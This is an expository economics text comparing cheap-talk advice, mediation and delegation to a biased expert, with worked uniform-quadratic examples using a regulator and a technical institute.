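# Delegating decisions to biased experts versus asking them for advice

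## Two ways to use an expert who wants something different

Ministers, legislatures and regulators often have to decide matters that somebody else understands better. They can ask for advice and then decide themselves, or they can delegate the decision. Management textbooks tend to favour delegation, and teach a "delegation principle" that whoever has the relevant information should have the power to decide. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, point out that this principle assumes the informed party wants what the organisation wants. Economists have spent nearly fifty years studying cases where the two want different things.

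### A regulator, an institute and a scale from 0 to 1

Suppose a regulator must decide how strict the safeguards on a hazardous technology should be, on a scale from 0, the lightest regime it could ever want, to 1, the strictest. A technical institute has run tests and knows which level fits the actual danger, but the regulator does not. The institute gives more weight to accidents and less to users' costs than the regulator does, so it always wants safeguards that are 0.1 stricter. If the right level for the regulator is 0.6, the institute wants 0.7.

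The regulator is the *principal*, which starts with the right to decide. The institute is the *expert*, which knows more and prefers a different decision. (Many economists call the expert the "agent", and those who study communication often call the expert the "sender" and the principal the "receiver".) The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision and that only the expert knows, here the right level of strictness. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the decision the expert wants and the one the principal would want with the same information. In the example, b = 0.1, and both sides know it.

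To compare ways of using the institute, we need a measure of how badly each one does. Most of the worked results come from the *uniform-quadratic case*. The state, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the decision is a, the principal loses (a − θ)² and the expert loses (a − θ − b)², so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The bias, b, is the same in every state. Decisions can exceed 1, so an institute that is free to decide chooses 1.05 when the right level is 0.95.

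Economists like this case because they can solve it, and political scientists have used it heavily to study how legislatures deal with their committees. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) applies it to a treasury that sets a programme's budget and a spending agency that knows how well the programme can work locally. The agency wants more money than the treasury does, and the gap widens when the economic outlook is good, so a constant b is a simplification. The uniform distribution is also a simplification, and *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a principal that has no idea how likely the different states are, while keeping the squared losses and the constant bias.

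### Four arrangements

The regulator could ignore the institute and *decide alone*. If it knows only that every level is equally likely, its best choice is 0.5. That choice can be off by as much as half the scale, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Using the institute is worthwhile only if it makes the average loss lower than this.

The regulator could instead *ask* the institute for advice, then set whatever level it likes. Economists call this *cheap talk*: advice that the sender can give without expense or penalty, that nobody can verify and that binds nobody. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with separate research on verifiable disclosure, in which an expert can withhold a document but cannot forge one. If the institute could hand over test results proving that the right level is 0.6, much of the difficulty would go away. The difficulty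 remains when the institute's judgement goes beyond what it can prove.

Under *full delegation*, the institute may take any decision and the regulator cannot reverse it. The institute always picks its own favourite level, which is 0.1 above the regulator's, so the regulator's loss is b² = 0.01 in every state.

*Limited delegation* lies in between. The regulator fixes in advance a set of permitted decisions, the *delegation set*, and the institute chooses freely from it. If the set has a ceiling of 0.8 and the right level is 0.75, the institute wants 0.85 but has to settle for 0.8, which is closer to the right level. If the right level is 0.95, the same ceiling makes the regulator worse off, because it holds the decision 0.15 too low, while a free institute would have overshot by only 0.10.

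Delegation requires a good deal of *commitment*, meaning the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a rule or a grant of authority, whereas asking for advice requires none. Suppose the regulator hands over the decision but keeps the power to reverse it. If the institute picks 0.7, the regulator knows that b is 0.1, so it infers that the right level is 0.6 and wants to set that instead. An institute that expects this will pick something higher than 0.7, the regulator will discount that too, and the decision will turn back into advice. Full delegation therefore works only if the regulator leaves in place a decision that it knows is wrong by its own standards. Krishna and Morgan observe that authority inside firms is rarely that absolute, since senior managers can and do intervene case by case.

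### Why not pay for good advice?

Krishna and Morgan exclude contracts that pay an expert, such as the institute, according to how close its advice came to the truth. Such a contract has to refer to the state, which a third party, such as a court, may be unable to verify even after the event. For example, if the regulator sets safeguards at 0.6 and no accident follows, nobody can tell whether 0.4 would have been enough.

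Payment could still depend on something everyone can see, such as the advice or the decision that follows. Most work on delegation leaves this out as well. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) assume that the principal cannot commit to such payments, which reduces the contracting problem to choosing a delegation set. The assumption seems fair for public bodies, which are usually funded by a budget and not by a fee that varies with what they recommend.

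Krishna and Morgan worked out what happens without it. In their main model, the principal promises payments that depend on the expert's report, cannot fine the expert, and keeps the decision. The principal can then buy complete honesty. The institute is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so the payments have to reward low reports. In the uniform-quadratic case, the cheapest schedule that secures honesty pays 2b(1 − θ) for a report of θ. With b = 0.1, a report of 0.6 earns 0.08 and a report of 0.7 earns 0.06, in the same units as the losses. If the truth is 0.6, exaggerating to 0.7 gets the institute the decision it wants and saves it a loss of 0.01, but it forfeits 0.02 in payment, which leaves it 0.01 worse off than if it had been honest.

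Paying for complete honesty also costs more than it is worth. The payments average b, which is 0.1 in the example, more than the regulator loses by deciding without advice and ten times what it loses by delegating the decision without payment. Krishna and Morgan prove that a principal should never buy complete honesty, even outside the uniform-quadratic case. Under the best contract in the uniform-quadratic case, the principal pays for exact reports only when the state is low, over at most a quarter of the range, and pays nothing for vague ones. Even this contract beats full delegation only when b exceeds 0.244, nearly a quarter of the scale.

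If the principal can commit to decisions as well as payments, however, the best contract combines payments for low choices with a cap on high ones. This contract beats full delegation at any bias, and its advantage grows as the expert's preferences move further from the principal's. Leaving out payments therefore makes the analysis less general, though this matters least when their preferences are close.

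### Biased or mistaken

An expert can give unwelcome advice because it wants something different or because it has made a mistake. Suppose the institute reports a *credence* (a degree of belief stated as a probability) of 5% that light safeguards will end in catastrophe. If the evidence supports only 1%, the institute is mistaken. If the evidence supports 5%, but the institute wants stricter safeguards than the regulator does at that probability because it minds a catastrophe more, the institute is biased. It may make the same recommendation in both cases. Better data can correct the mistake, and the institute should welcome that, but data won't remove the bias, because the bias isn't an error.

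In the standard model, the expert observes the state exactly. This strong assumption isolates the expert's bias, which is what makes the choice between asking and delegating matter. Suppose an institute has no bias but its tests are noisy. If the regulator has no information of its own, it can do no better than adopt the institute's best estimate, so asking and delegating lead to the same decision. A constant error in the institute's instruments also matters little if the regulator knows about it and the institute reports its readings unaltered, because the regulator can subtract the error.

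The regulator can't correct for the institute's bias by subtracting it from the reported level. If the institute knows the regulator will subtract 0.1, it adds 0.2. If the regulator anticipates this and subtracts 0.2, the institute adds 0.3. The two can't settle on any figure while the institute still reveals the exact level.

An institute may read the same test results more pessimistically than the regulator does, and stand by its reading. This is a borderline case, but the definition used here counts the institute as biased, whether or not its reading is correct. It wants a different decision on the same information, so it has the same reason as any other biased expert to slant its advice.

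### From Holmström to Dessein

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem of how much discretion to give someone who knows more but may want something else. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the expert picks one of them after seeing the state of the world. Holmström wrote the thesis in operations research at Stanford under Robert Wilson, according to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*. Some lists, including the 2025 annotated bibliography *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, date it to 1978. The work circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper in 1980 and was published as a book chapter, "On the Theory of Delegation", in 1984.

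Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of asking an expert for advice in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the principal cannot commit to anything and the expert can only talk, so the expert reports a range that contains the state instead of the state itself. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey circulated a related paper in 1981, which was published in 2007. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct version and confirmed the theorem. Crawford and Sobel already cite Holmström's 1980 paper on delegation, so the theory of advice did not come first, even though the publication dates suggest it did.

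Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the study of decisions without payments in 1991. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits them with showing that when interests diverge substantially, communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the expert. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared asking an expert for advice with handing over the decision. He found that the decision-maker does better to hand it over unless the expert's bias is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Alonso and Matouschek's 2008 paper then gave a general account of which limits on the expert's choices are best.

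Foerster and Habermacher describe Dessein's comparison as one between a loss of information and a loss of control. When the regulator asks for advice, it keeps control and uses whatever it learns for its own ends. But the institute has a known reason to exaggerate, so the regulator cannot take a precise figure at face value, and the decision doesn't reflect everything the institute knows. When the regulator delegates the decision, the institute uses everything it knows, but the result is 0.1 too high. Limiting the institute's choices trades one loss against the other. As He and colleagues put it, a set of permitted choices that is too tight excludes some that would have suited both parties, and one that is too loose lets the expert act against the principal.

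A larger bias increases both the loss of control and the loss of information, so the principal cannot decide whether to keep the decision just by knowing that the expert is biased. The loss of control is b². The loss of information is harder to calculate because it depends on how much an institute with known leanings can say and still be believed.

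## Estimating how much a biased expert's advice conveys

An institute with a known bias can still give the regulator useful but rough advice. In the uniform-quadratic case of Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, an institute with a bias of 0.1 can credibly say only whether the right level of safeguards is below or above 0.3. Solving this case takes only school algebra.

### Why the institute can't give an exact figure

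The regulator can't take the institute's figure at face value, and subtracting the bias fails because the institute adds whatever it expects the regulator to subtract. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that the same problem defeats any code from which the regulator can work out the exact level. If the level is 0.6 and the institute wants 0.7, it can send the code for 0.7, and the regulator will decode it and set 0.7. Full honesty is therefore not an *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change while the other keeps to its own. An institute that reports the probability of an accident has a similar reason to overstate it.

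Vague reports can remain credible because they rule out small exaggerations. If the institute can only say "low" or "high", it can't raise the decision by just 0.1. It has to choose between two decisions that are far apart, and when the right level is well inside the low range, the high decision is too strict even for the institute.

### Where the intervals fall

Suppose an institute with a bias of 0.1 can send two messages, "low" for levels below 0.5 and "high" for the rest. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that the level is between 0 and 0.5, so its best choice is the midpoint, 0.25. If it hears "high", it sets 0.75. An institute that finds a level of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is 0.30 from the low decision and only 0.20 from the high one. It will say "high", so the dividing line can't be at 0.5.

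The line has to be at 0.3, where the institute is indifferent between the two messages. The regulator then sets 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". When the level is exactly 0.3, the institute wants 0.4, which is halfway between those decisions. It prefers the low decision below 0.3 and the high one above it, so it has no reason to mislead.

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. Let the dividing points be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on, up to t_N = 1. The regulator always chooses the midpoint of the interval it hears. An institute at the dividing point tᵢ wants tᵢ + b, and it is indifferent between the messages on either side only if this is halfway between the two midpoints:

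tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The institute's advice becomes less precise as the level rises, because the institute is tempted to exaggerate upwards and a low report is easier to believe.

The 4b rule also limits how many messages there can be. If the shortest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. This leaves room for a positive ℓ only if

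b < 1/(2N(N − 1))

An expert can convey two distinct messages only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. Once the bias reaches 1/4, a single report conveys nothing.

### What the regulator loses

When the regulator knows only that the level lies in an interval of length ℓ, its average squared error is ℓ²/12. The level falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the average loss. Adding up the N intervals gives

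loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the regulator would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

With b = 0.05, the institute can send three messages. The dividing points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the regulator sets 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. The top message covers more than half the scale. The average loss is 0.0159, about a fifth of the 0.0833 that the regulator loses by deciding alone. With b = 0.1, the institute can send only two messages, and the loss is 0.0308. With b above 0.25, the regulator learns nothing and the loss is the full 0.0833.

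The institute loses too. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, point out that the expert's average loss equals the principal's plus b². The regulator always sets the average level given what it has heard, so the institute can't raise decisions on average. With b = 0.1, the institute loses 0.0408, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth and so be believed.

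### Why assume the most informative advice?

These figures assume that the two sides use as many messages as the bias allows, but they may use fewer. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that an equilibrium exists for every number of messages from one up to the maximum. With b = 0.05, the regulator could lose 0.0159 with three messages, 0.0233 with two or 0.0833 with one.

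Economists call the one-message case *babbling*. The institute sends the same message whatever it finds, and the regulator ignores it and sets 0.5. Neither side can do better by changing course alone, because the message carries no information and the regulator would ignore any other message. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium at every bias, however small.

Most applied work assumes the most informative equilibrium, usually because both sides do better in it on average. Chen and colleagues find this reason unconvincing. It holds if the two sides agree on how to communicate before the institute runs its tests, but once the institute has its results, it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. With b = 0.1, an institute that finds a level of 0.4 wants 0.5. It gets 0.5 in the babbling equilibrium but 0.65 in the two-message equilibrium.

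The usual tests for implausible equilibria don't help, because they depend on how the principal would interpret an unexpected message. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, the expert can use every possible message in equilibrium, so none is unexpected. Joseph Farrell's 1993 test, which assumes that some messages always go unused, is too strict. In the uniform-quadratic case, it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

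Chen and colleagues propose a milder condition called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if an institute that finds the lowest possible level, 0, does at least as well by accepting the equilibrium decision as by proving what it found. With b = 0.1, such an institute wants a decision of 0.1. Babbling leads to a decision of 0.5, so the institute would rather prove that the level is 0 and get a decision of 0. The two-message equilibrium leads to a decision of 0.15, which the institute prefers to 0. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the most informative equilibrium meets the condition.

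Chen and colleagues defend this condition, which may look arbitrary because the institute usually can't prove anything, by making the model slightly more realistic. They add either a small penalty for lying or a small chance that each side is naive, meaning that the institute tells the truth or the regulator takes its claims at face value. They then let the addition shrink towards zero. If higher levels never lead to lower claims (and, with a penalty for lying, higher claims never lead to lower decisions), only equilibria that satisfy the condition can remain in the limit.

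In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion by considering how people might learn to communicate. They require both the expert and the decision-maker to use monotonic strategies. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies then leaves only one equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other end up in it.

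These arguments make the most informative equilibrium a sensible forecast, but they don't guarantee it. Jain and Roy, who also adopt it, concede that nothing in the model rules out babbling. A regulator should therefore treat 0.0308 as the least it can expect to lose by asking for a single report, since it would lose more under babbling.

### A mediator who garbles the message

The regulator can do better by using a neutral mediator. The institute reports privately to the mediator, who recommends a decision that the regulator is free to reject. A mediator who only passes on the report, or leaves out parts of it, adds nothing, because the institute could do the same itself. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for any bias below 0.5, the best mediator must sometimes choose a recommendation at random.

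Under their rule with b = 0.1, the institute tells the mediator the true level. About 99.2% of the time, the mediator recommends 0.1 if the level is below 0.04, 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. The other 0.8% of the time, the mediator recommends 0.1 whatever the level is.

Adding errors helps because it makes the institute willing to send the lowest message when it is true. Without errors, a regulator that heard "below 0.04" would set 0.02. An institute with a level of 0.03 wants 0.13, so it would claim the level was in the next interval and get 0.18. With errors added, one in six recommendations of 0.1 is a false alarm that could have come from any level. The average level behind that recommendation is therefore 0.1, so the regulator follows it. The institute at 0.03 now prefers 0.1 to 0.18 and tells the truth. The regulator gets three distinct recommendations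 instead of two, which outweighs the occasional error.

For biases b up to 0.5, the lowest average loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3. For larger biases, mediation is useless. The table compares this loss with the loss from asking the institute directly for a single report.

| Bias | Most messages without a mediator | Loss without a mediator | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
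| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A mediator barely helps when the bias is small and helps most around 0.25, where direct advice has just stopped conveying any information. Jain and Roy show that, for biases below 0.5, direct advice matches the best mediator only when the bias has the form 1/(2N²), such as 0.125 or 0.056. For small biases, the formula gives a loss from asking of about b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss.

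The mediator can be an unreliable channel rather than a person. Goltsman and colleagues borrowed their rule from Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura, who imagined a channel that sometimes replaces the institute's message with a random one. It matters that neither side can tell when this has happened. More generally, according to *Mediated Disclosure* (2026), Emir Kamenica and Xiao Lin have proved that, apart from knife-edge cases, a mediator improves on cheap talk exactly when the sender values the mediator's ability to randomise.

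Goltsman and colleagues show that, for biases up to 1/8, a two-round conversation devised by Krishna and Morgan does as well as a mediator. With b = 0.1, the institute first says whether the level is below 0.2. If it is, the regulator sets 0.1. If not, the two sides exchange messages simultaneously to run a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 4/9, the conversation ends and the regulator sets 0.6. Otherwise, the institute says whether the level is below 0.4, and the regulator sets 0.3 if it is or 0.7 if it isn't.

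The lottery gives the institute a reason to report truthfully in the first round. At a level of 0.15 it wants 0.25, and it would claim a higher level if this led to 0.3 for certain, but not if it carried a 4/9 risk of getting 0.6. The regulator's average loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best mediator.

For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can do as well as a mediator. A single report conveys no information when the bias is above 1/4, but longer conversations can still be informative for some of these biases. The known examples only cover biases up to about 0.354.

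### When lying is costly or the listener is naive

Advisers often reveal more than these equilibria allow, as *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found with language models. One possible reason is that lying has drawbacks for the adviser. An institute may fear an audit, need staff time to doctor its records or employ people who dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to the institute's loss. If the institute claims m when the level is θ, its loss rises by k(m − θ)². With k = 1, a claim that is 0.1 too high hurts the institute as much as a decision that is 0.1 away from the one it wants.

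With b = 0.1 and k = 1, this reduces the regulator's average loss from 0.0308 to about 0.0002. When the true level is 0.6, the institute claims almost exactly 0.7, and the regulator subtracts 0.1 and sets 0.6. Subtraction works because each further exaggeration costs the institute more than the last, and at 0.1 above the truth the extra cost cancels the extra gain. If exaggeration cost nothing, the institute could always add a little more, and subtraction would fail. The institute reveals every level below about 0.86. Above that it claims 1, and the regulator sets 0.93.

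The institute gains little by exaggerating. When the true value is 0.6, it bears the burden of lying and the regulator still makes the decision it would have made knowing the truth. But the institute can't stop, because a regulator that expects exaggeration would take an honest claim of 0.6 to mean 0.5.

Reports near the top of the scale remain somewhat vague however high the cost of lying is, because each institute has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from one with a slightly lower level, and no claim can exceed 1. This vague range shrinks as the cost of lying rises. As the cost falls, the intervals of cheap talk return, with nearly every institute claiming the maximum. Lying costs also make advice useful at larger biases. In the equilibria Kartik studies, the institute reveals something whenever b is below k + 1/4, whereas cheap talk in a single report needs b below 1/4.

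Naive listeners have a similar effect. If the regulator might take the report at face value, a large exaggeration could produce a decision that is too strict even for the institute. Kartik shows that a probability q of facing such a regulator works like a lying cost of k = q/(1 − q), so an even chance corresponds to k = 1. The claim with the lowest lying cost is then the institute's own preferred level instead of the truth, because a naive regulator does whatever the institute recommends.

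Ottaviani considers the case where the institute can claim levels as high as it likes, including levels above 1. The institute then adds b/q to the true level, where q is the chance that the regulator is naive. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, it claims 0.8 when the level is 0.6. A sophisticated regulator subtracts 0.2 and learns the exact level. A naive one sets 0.8 and loses 0.04, four times what it would lose if the institute recommended the level it prefers. If only one regulator in ten is naive, the institute exaggerates by 1.0, the whole length of the original scale. Ottaviani had retail investors and their financial advisers in mind. In that market, sophisticated investors learn everything the adviser knows because the adviser also has naive clients, and each naive client loses more money when naive clients are rarer.

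## Comparing advice with full delegation

If the regulator asks an institute with a bias of 0.1 for a single report, it loses at least 0.0308 on average. If it delegates the decision permanently, the institute sets every level 0.1 too high and the regulator loses 0.01, about a third as much. Dessein proved in 2002 that delegation works better than advice in a much wider class of cases, as long as the bias is small.

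### Dessein's theorem

The theorem compares cheap talk with full delegation. The state can lie anywhere in an interval, and some values may be likelier than others. The expert observes the state exactly and always wants a decision higher than the principal's preferred one by an amount b, which both sides know. Each side's loss depends only on the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. The loss is also convex, so each equal step further away adds at least as much loss as the last.

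Under these assumptions, if b is small enough, the principal's average loss is lower with full delegation than with even the most informative cheap talk. Ottaviani, who compared the two arrangements at about the same time, summarises the theorem this way.

How small the bias must be for delegation to beat advice depends on the distribution of the state. If every level is equally likely, delegation is better whenever a single report can convey any information, which is true for every bias below 0.25.

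### From small biases to large ones

The table gives the regulator's average loss in the uniform-quadratic case.

| Bias | Asking for a single report | Best mediated advice | Full delegation | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

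The regulator's loss from asking for a single report is more than six times the loss from delegating when the bias is 0.05, and about 1.5 times when it is 0.2. These figures make advice look better than it is because they leave out the risk of babbling. Delegation avoids that risk because it has only one equilibrium, according to *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022).

When the institute's bias b is 0.3, the ranking changes. Its report conveys nothing, and letting it decide is worse than ignoring it. With squared losses, the expected loss is b² under delegation and the variance of the state when deciding alone, so for any distribution, delegation is better than deciding alone if b is less than the state's standard deviation. When the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.289, which is slightly less than 0.3.

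When the expert's bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, a single report conveys nothing, but as Ottaviani notes, the principal still does better to let the expert decide than to decide alone. The expert cannot credibly say what it knows, but it uses that knowledge when it decides. Above 0.289, the principal does better to decide alone.

Whether a bias is too large for delegation depends on how much the regulator already knows. Suppose earlier research has shown that the right level is between 0.4 and 0.6. A regulator that sets 0.5 then loses only 0.0033 on average, a third of what it would lose by delegating to an institute with a bias of 0.1. Delegating to this institute beats deciding alone only if the range of possible levels is wider than about 0.35.

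The institute always gains from having control. With a bias of 0.3, it loses 0.1733 on average if the regulator decides alone and nothing if it decides itself, while the regulator is only 0.0067 worse off under delegation. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, let the two sides trade money for authority. In their model, an expert whose aims are close to the principal's can charge a fee for taking the decision, while one with more distant aims has to pay to take it. If both sides care equally about the decision relative to money, the uniform-quadratic case always ends in delegation. A regulator that can't accept payment from the institute has to choose whether to delegate based on its own losses alone.

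### Why a small bias harms advice more

With a bias of 0.1, a regulator that asks the institute for advice will set 0.15 if it hears "low" and 0.65 if it hears "high". If the regulator delegated instead, the institute would miss the right level by 0.1 every time. Asking gets the regulator closer than that 40% of the time. The rest of the time it misses by more, and by as much as 0.35 if the right level is 1 or just above 0.3. Because losses are squared, these larger misses outweigh the closer decisions, so delegating gives a lower average loss.

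A smaller bias reduces these misses only slowly, because each interval is 4b longer than the one below it and the extra length adds up along the scale. With b = 0.01, the institute can send seven messages. The lowest covers an interval of only 0.023, but the highest covers 0.263, which is 26 times the bias. A regulator that hears the highest message can miss by as much as 0.13.

The formulas for advice show how this works in general. When b is small, the largest possible number of messages, N, is roughly 1/√(2b), so the average interval has a length of about √(2b). Putting N² = 1/(2b) into the formula for the regulator's loss gives

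loss from advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 ≈ b/6 + b/6 = b/3

Half of this loss comes from the average length of the intervals and half from their unequal lengths. The loss from delegation is b², so if the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.01, that loss falls by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The loss from advice falls only by a factor of about nine, from 0.0308 to 0.0033. Delegation must therefore be better than advice once the bias is small, however much the regulator minds errors.

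### Better conversations don't close the gap

A mediator or a longer conversation can extract more information from the institute than a single report does. Goltsman and colleagues used two facts about the institute's average loss to derive a limit on how much more.

Call the regulator's average loss L. The institute's average loss under any form of advice is then L + b². The institute must also have no reason to pass off one level as a slightly different one. This condition determines how its loss changes as the level rises, starting from the loss Z of an institute that finds a level of 0. Averaged over the whole scale, the institute's loss comes to Z + b − 2L. Setting the two expressions equal gives

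L = b(1 − b)/3 + Z/3

Since Z can't be negative, no form of advice brings the regulator's loss below b(1 − b)/3. The two-message report at b = 0.1 fits the formula. An institute that finds a level of 0 wants 0.1 and gets 0.15, so Z is 0.0025 and L is 0.0300 + 0.0008, or 0.0308. The best mediator removes the second term by giving this institute exactly what it wants.

When b is below 1/4, the regulator's expected loss from full delegation, b², is smaller than b(1 − b)/3, the lowest expected loss achievable with a mediator. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation, however many rounds it has, so for these biases the regulator can't improve on full delegation by organising the advice better. This also proves the theorem for single reports in the uniform-quadratic case, because those reports are informative only when b is below 1/4.

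The best mediated advice beats full delegation when the expert's bias is above 1/4, and it also beats deciding alone up to a bias of 0.5. At a bias of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.0700 with mediated advice, 0.0900 with delegation and 0.0833 when deciding alone. A regulator facing an institute this biased would do better to set up a neutral mediator than to hand over the decision or ignore the institute.

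### Other losses and other distributions

Squared losses exaggerate the cost of large misses, so they might seem to favour delegation unfairly. They don't affect which arrangement wins when every level is equally likely. For any symmetric convex loss, the regulator still chooses the midpoint of the interval it hears, and the institute still compares distances, so the dividing points stay where they were. With N messages, the regulator's decision misses the right level by an average distance of

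1/(4N) + b²N(N² − 1)/3

The average miss after advice is larger than the miss after delegation, which equals the bias b, whenever b is below 1/4. With b = 0.1, the average miss is 0.145 after advice and 0.1 after delegation. With b = 0.2, the averages are almost equal, at 0.205 and 0.2, but only the miss after advice varies. A convex loss penalises both a larger average miss and a more variable one, so delegation gives a lower expected loss.

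The more a regulator minds large misses, the stronger the case for delegating. In the abstract of a 2000 version of his paper, Dessein lists the principal's risk aversion among the things that determine the benefits of delegation. If the alternative is deciding alone, a regulator whose loss equals the size of the miss should delegate up to a bias of 0.25. The limit rises to 0.289 if the loss is the square of the miss, and to 0.334 if it is the fourth power.

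The distribution matters more. The theorem carries over to smooth distributions because they look uniform over a short enough stretch, so the intervals still grow by roughly 4b each time and end up much longer than a small bias. But a bias that looks small may not be small enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose the right level is always in the bottom 5% or the top 5% of the scale, because the technology is either nearly harmless or very dangerous. An institute with a bias of 0.1 can then say "low" or "high" and be believed, because an institute that wants slightly more than the low decision is still far from wanting the high one. The regulator loses about 0.0002 by asking for advice and 0.01 by delegating.

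In this example, delegation is better than asking for advice only when the bias is below about 0.014. The comparison depends on how much uncertainty remains after the institute has said everything it can credibly say, which here is very little. So asking is better at a bias of 0.1, even though that is small relative to the regulator's overall uncertainty (the standard deviation of the state is 0.475). If the right level could only be 0 or 1, any institute with a bias below 0.5 would tell the truth, and the regulator would lose nothing by asking. A regulator should therefore check that its problem is really one of degree, and not close to a choice between two levels, before it relies on the theorem.

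### Handing control to an intermediary

A principal can also delegate the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between the principal's and the expert's. Dessein identified cases in which this is the best choice. Unlike a mediator, the intermediary makes the decision itself. It knows no more than the principal, so it has to ask the expert, but the expert reveals more to it because their preferences are closer.

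Suppose the institute's bias is 0.3 and the regulator gives the decision to a board with a bias of 0.15. The board and the institute are then 0.15 apart, which is close enough for the institute to report credibly whether the level is below 0.2 ("low") or above it ("high"). If the report is "low", the board estimates the level at 0.1 and sets 0.25. If it is "high", the board estimates 0.6 and sets 0.75. If the institute finds a level of 0.2, it wants 0.5, which is halfway between these decisions, so it has no reason to mislead.

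The regulator loses 0.0225 because the board wants stricter safeguards than it does, and 0.0433 because the institute's advice is vague, for a total loss of 0.0658. Its loss would be 0.0833 if it decided alone, 0.0900 if it delegated fully to the institute, and 0.0700 if it used the best mediated advice.

In the uniform-quadratic case, an intermediary of this kind helps only when the expert's bias, b, is between 1/6 and about 0.354. If the regulator delegates to a board slightly closer to its own position than the institute is, by a distance d, the loss of control falls from b² to (b − d)², a reduction of about 2bd. But the institute now has to advise the board, which loses about d/3 in information. The reduction exceeds this loss only if b is above 1/6. Above about 0.354, even the best intermediary does worse than the regulator would by deciding alone.

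The gains are modest near the lower limit. When the expert's bias is 0.2, the best intermediary has a bias of about 0.145 and reduces the regulator's loss from 0.0400 to 0.0384. When the expert's bias is above about 0.23, the best intermediary is halfway between the two sides. Above about 0.32, a mediator does better than any intermediary.

The intermediary must also keep the decision. The institute is only 0.15 away from the board, so the board would lose 0.0433 by asking for advice and 0.0225 by letting the institute decide. Dessein's theorem applies to the board too, so a board that is free to pass the decision on will do so, and the regulator will lose the 0.0900 it was trying to avoid.

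Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, studies a chain of this kind, in which a minister gives authority to a senior official, who decides how much of it to pass to a better-informed junior. In the example, a board that can set a ceiling will let the institute choose any level up to 1. This stops the institute from overshooting at the top of the scale and reduces the regulator's loss from 0.0900 to 0.0720. The ceiling also helps slightly at smaller biases. With an institute bias of 0.1 and a board bias of 0.05, it reduces the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0093.

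Liang also finds that asking for advice can be better than delegating when the minister can reach the junior official only through the senior one and the two officials have opposite biases. If the senior is given control, he keeps the junior's decisions too low. If he instead relays the junior's reports, he can help the minister by garbling them, much as a neutral mediator would. Dessein's comparison assumes that the principal can deal with the expert directly.

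### What the theorem assumes about the expert and the grant

The theorem doesn't cover experts who have only partial information. Foerster and Habermacher cite work by Argenziano and colleagues and by Ivanov in which asking such experts for advice can do better than delegating, and Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that asking does better in some problems where the expert chooses what to learn. The theorem also requires a known bias. A regulator that thinks the institute's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 would lose 0.125 on average by delegating, more than by deciding alone. Finally, the theorem requires the decision to be a matter of degree. When the principal can only accept or reject a project, *Accept or Reject* finds that an uninformed principal gets the same outcome from informative advice as from delegation.

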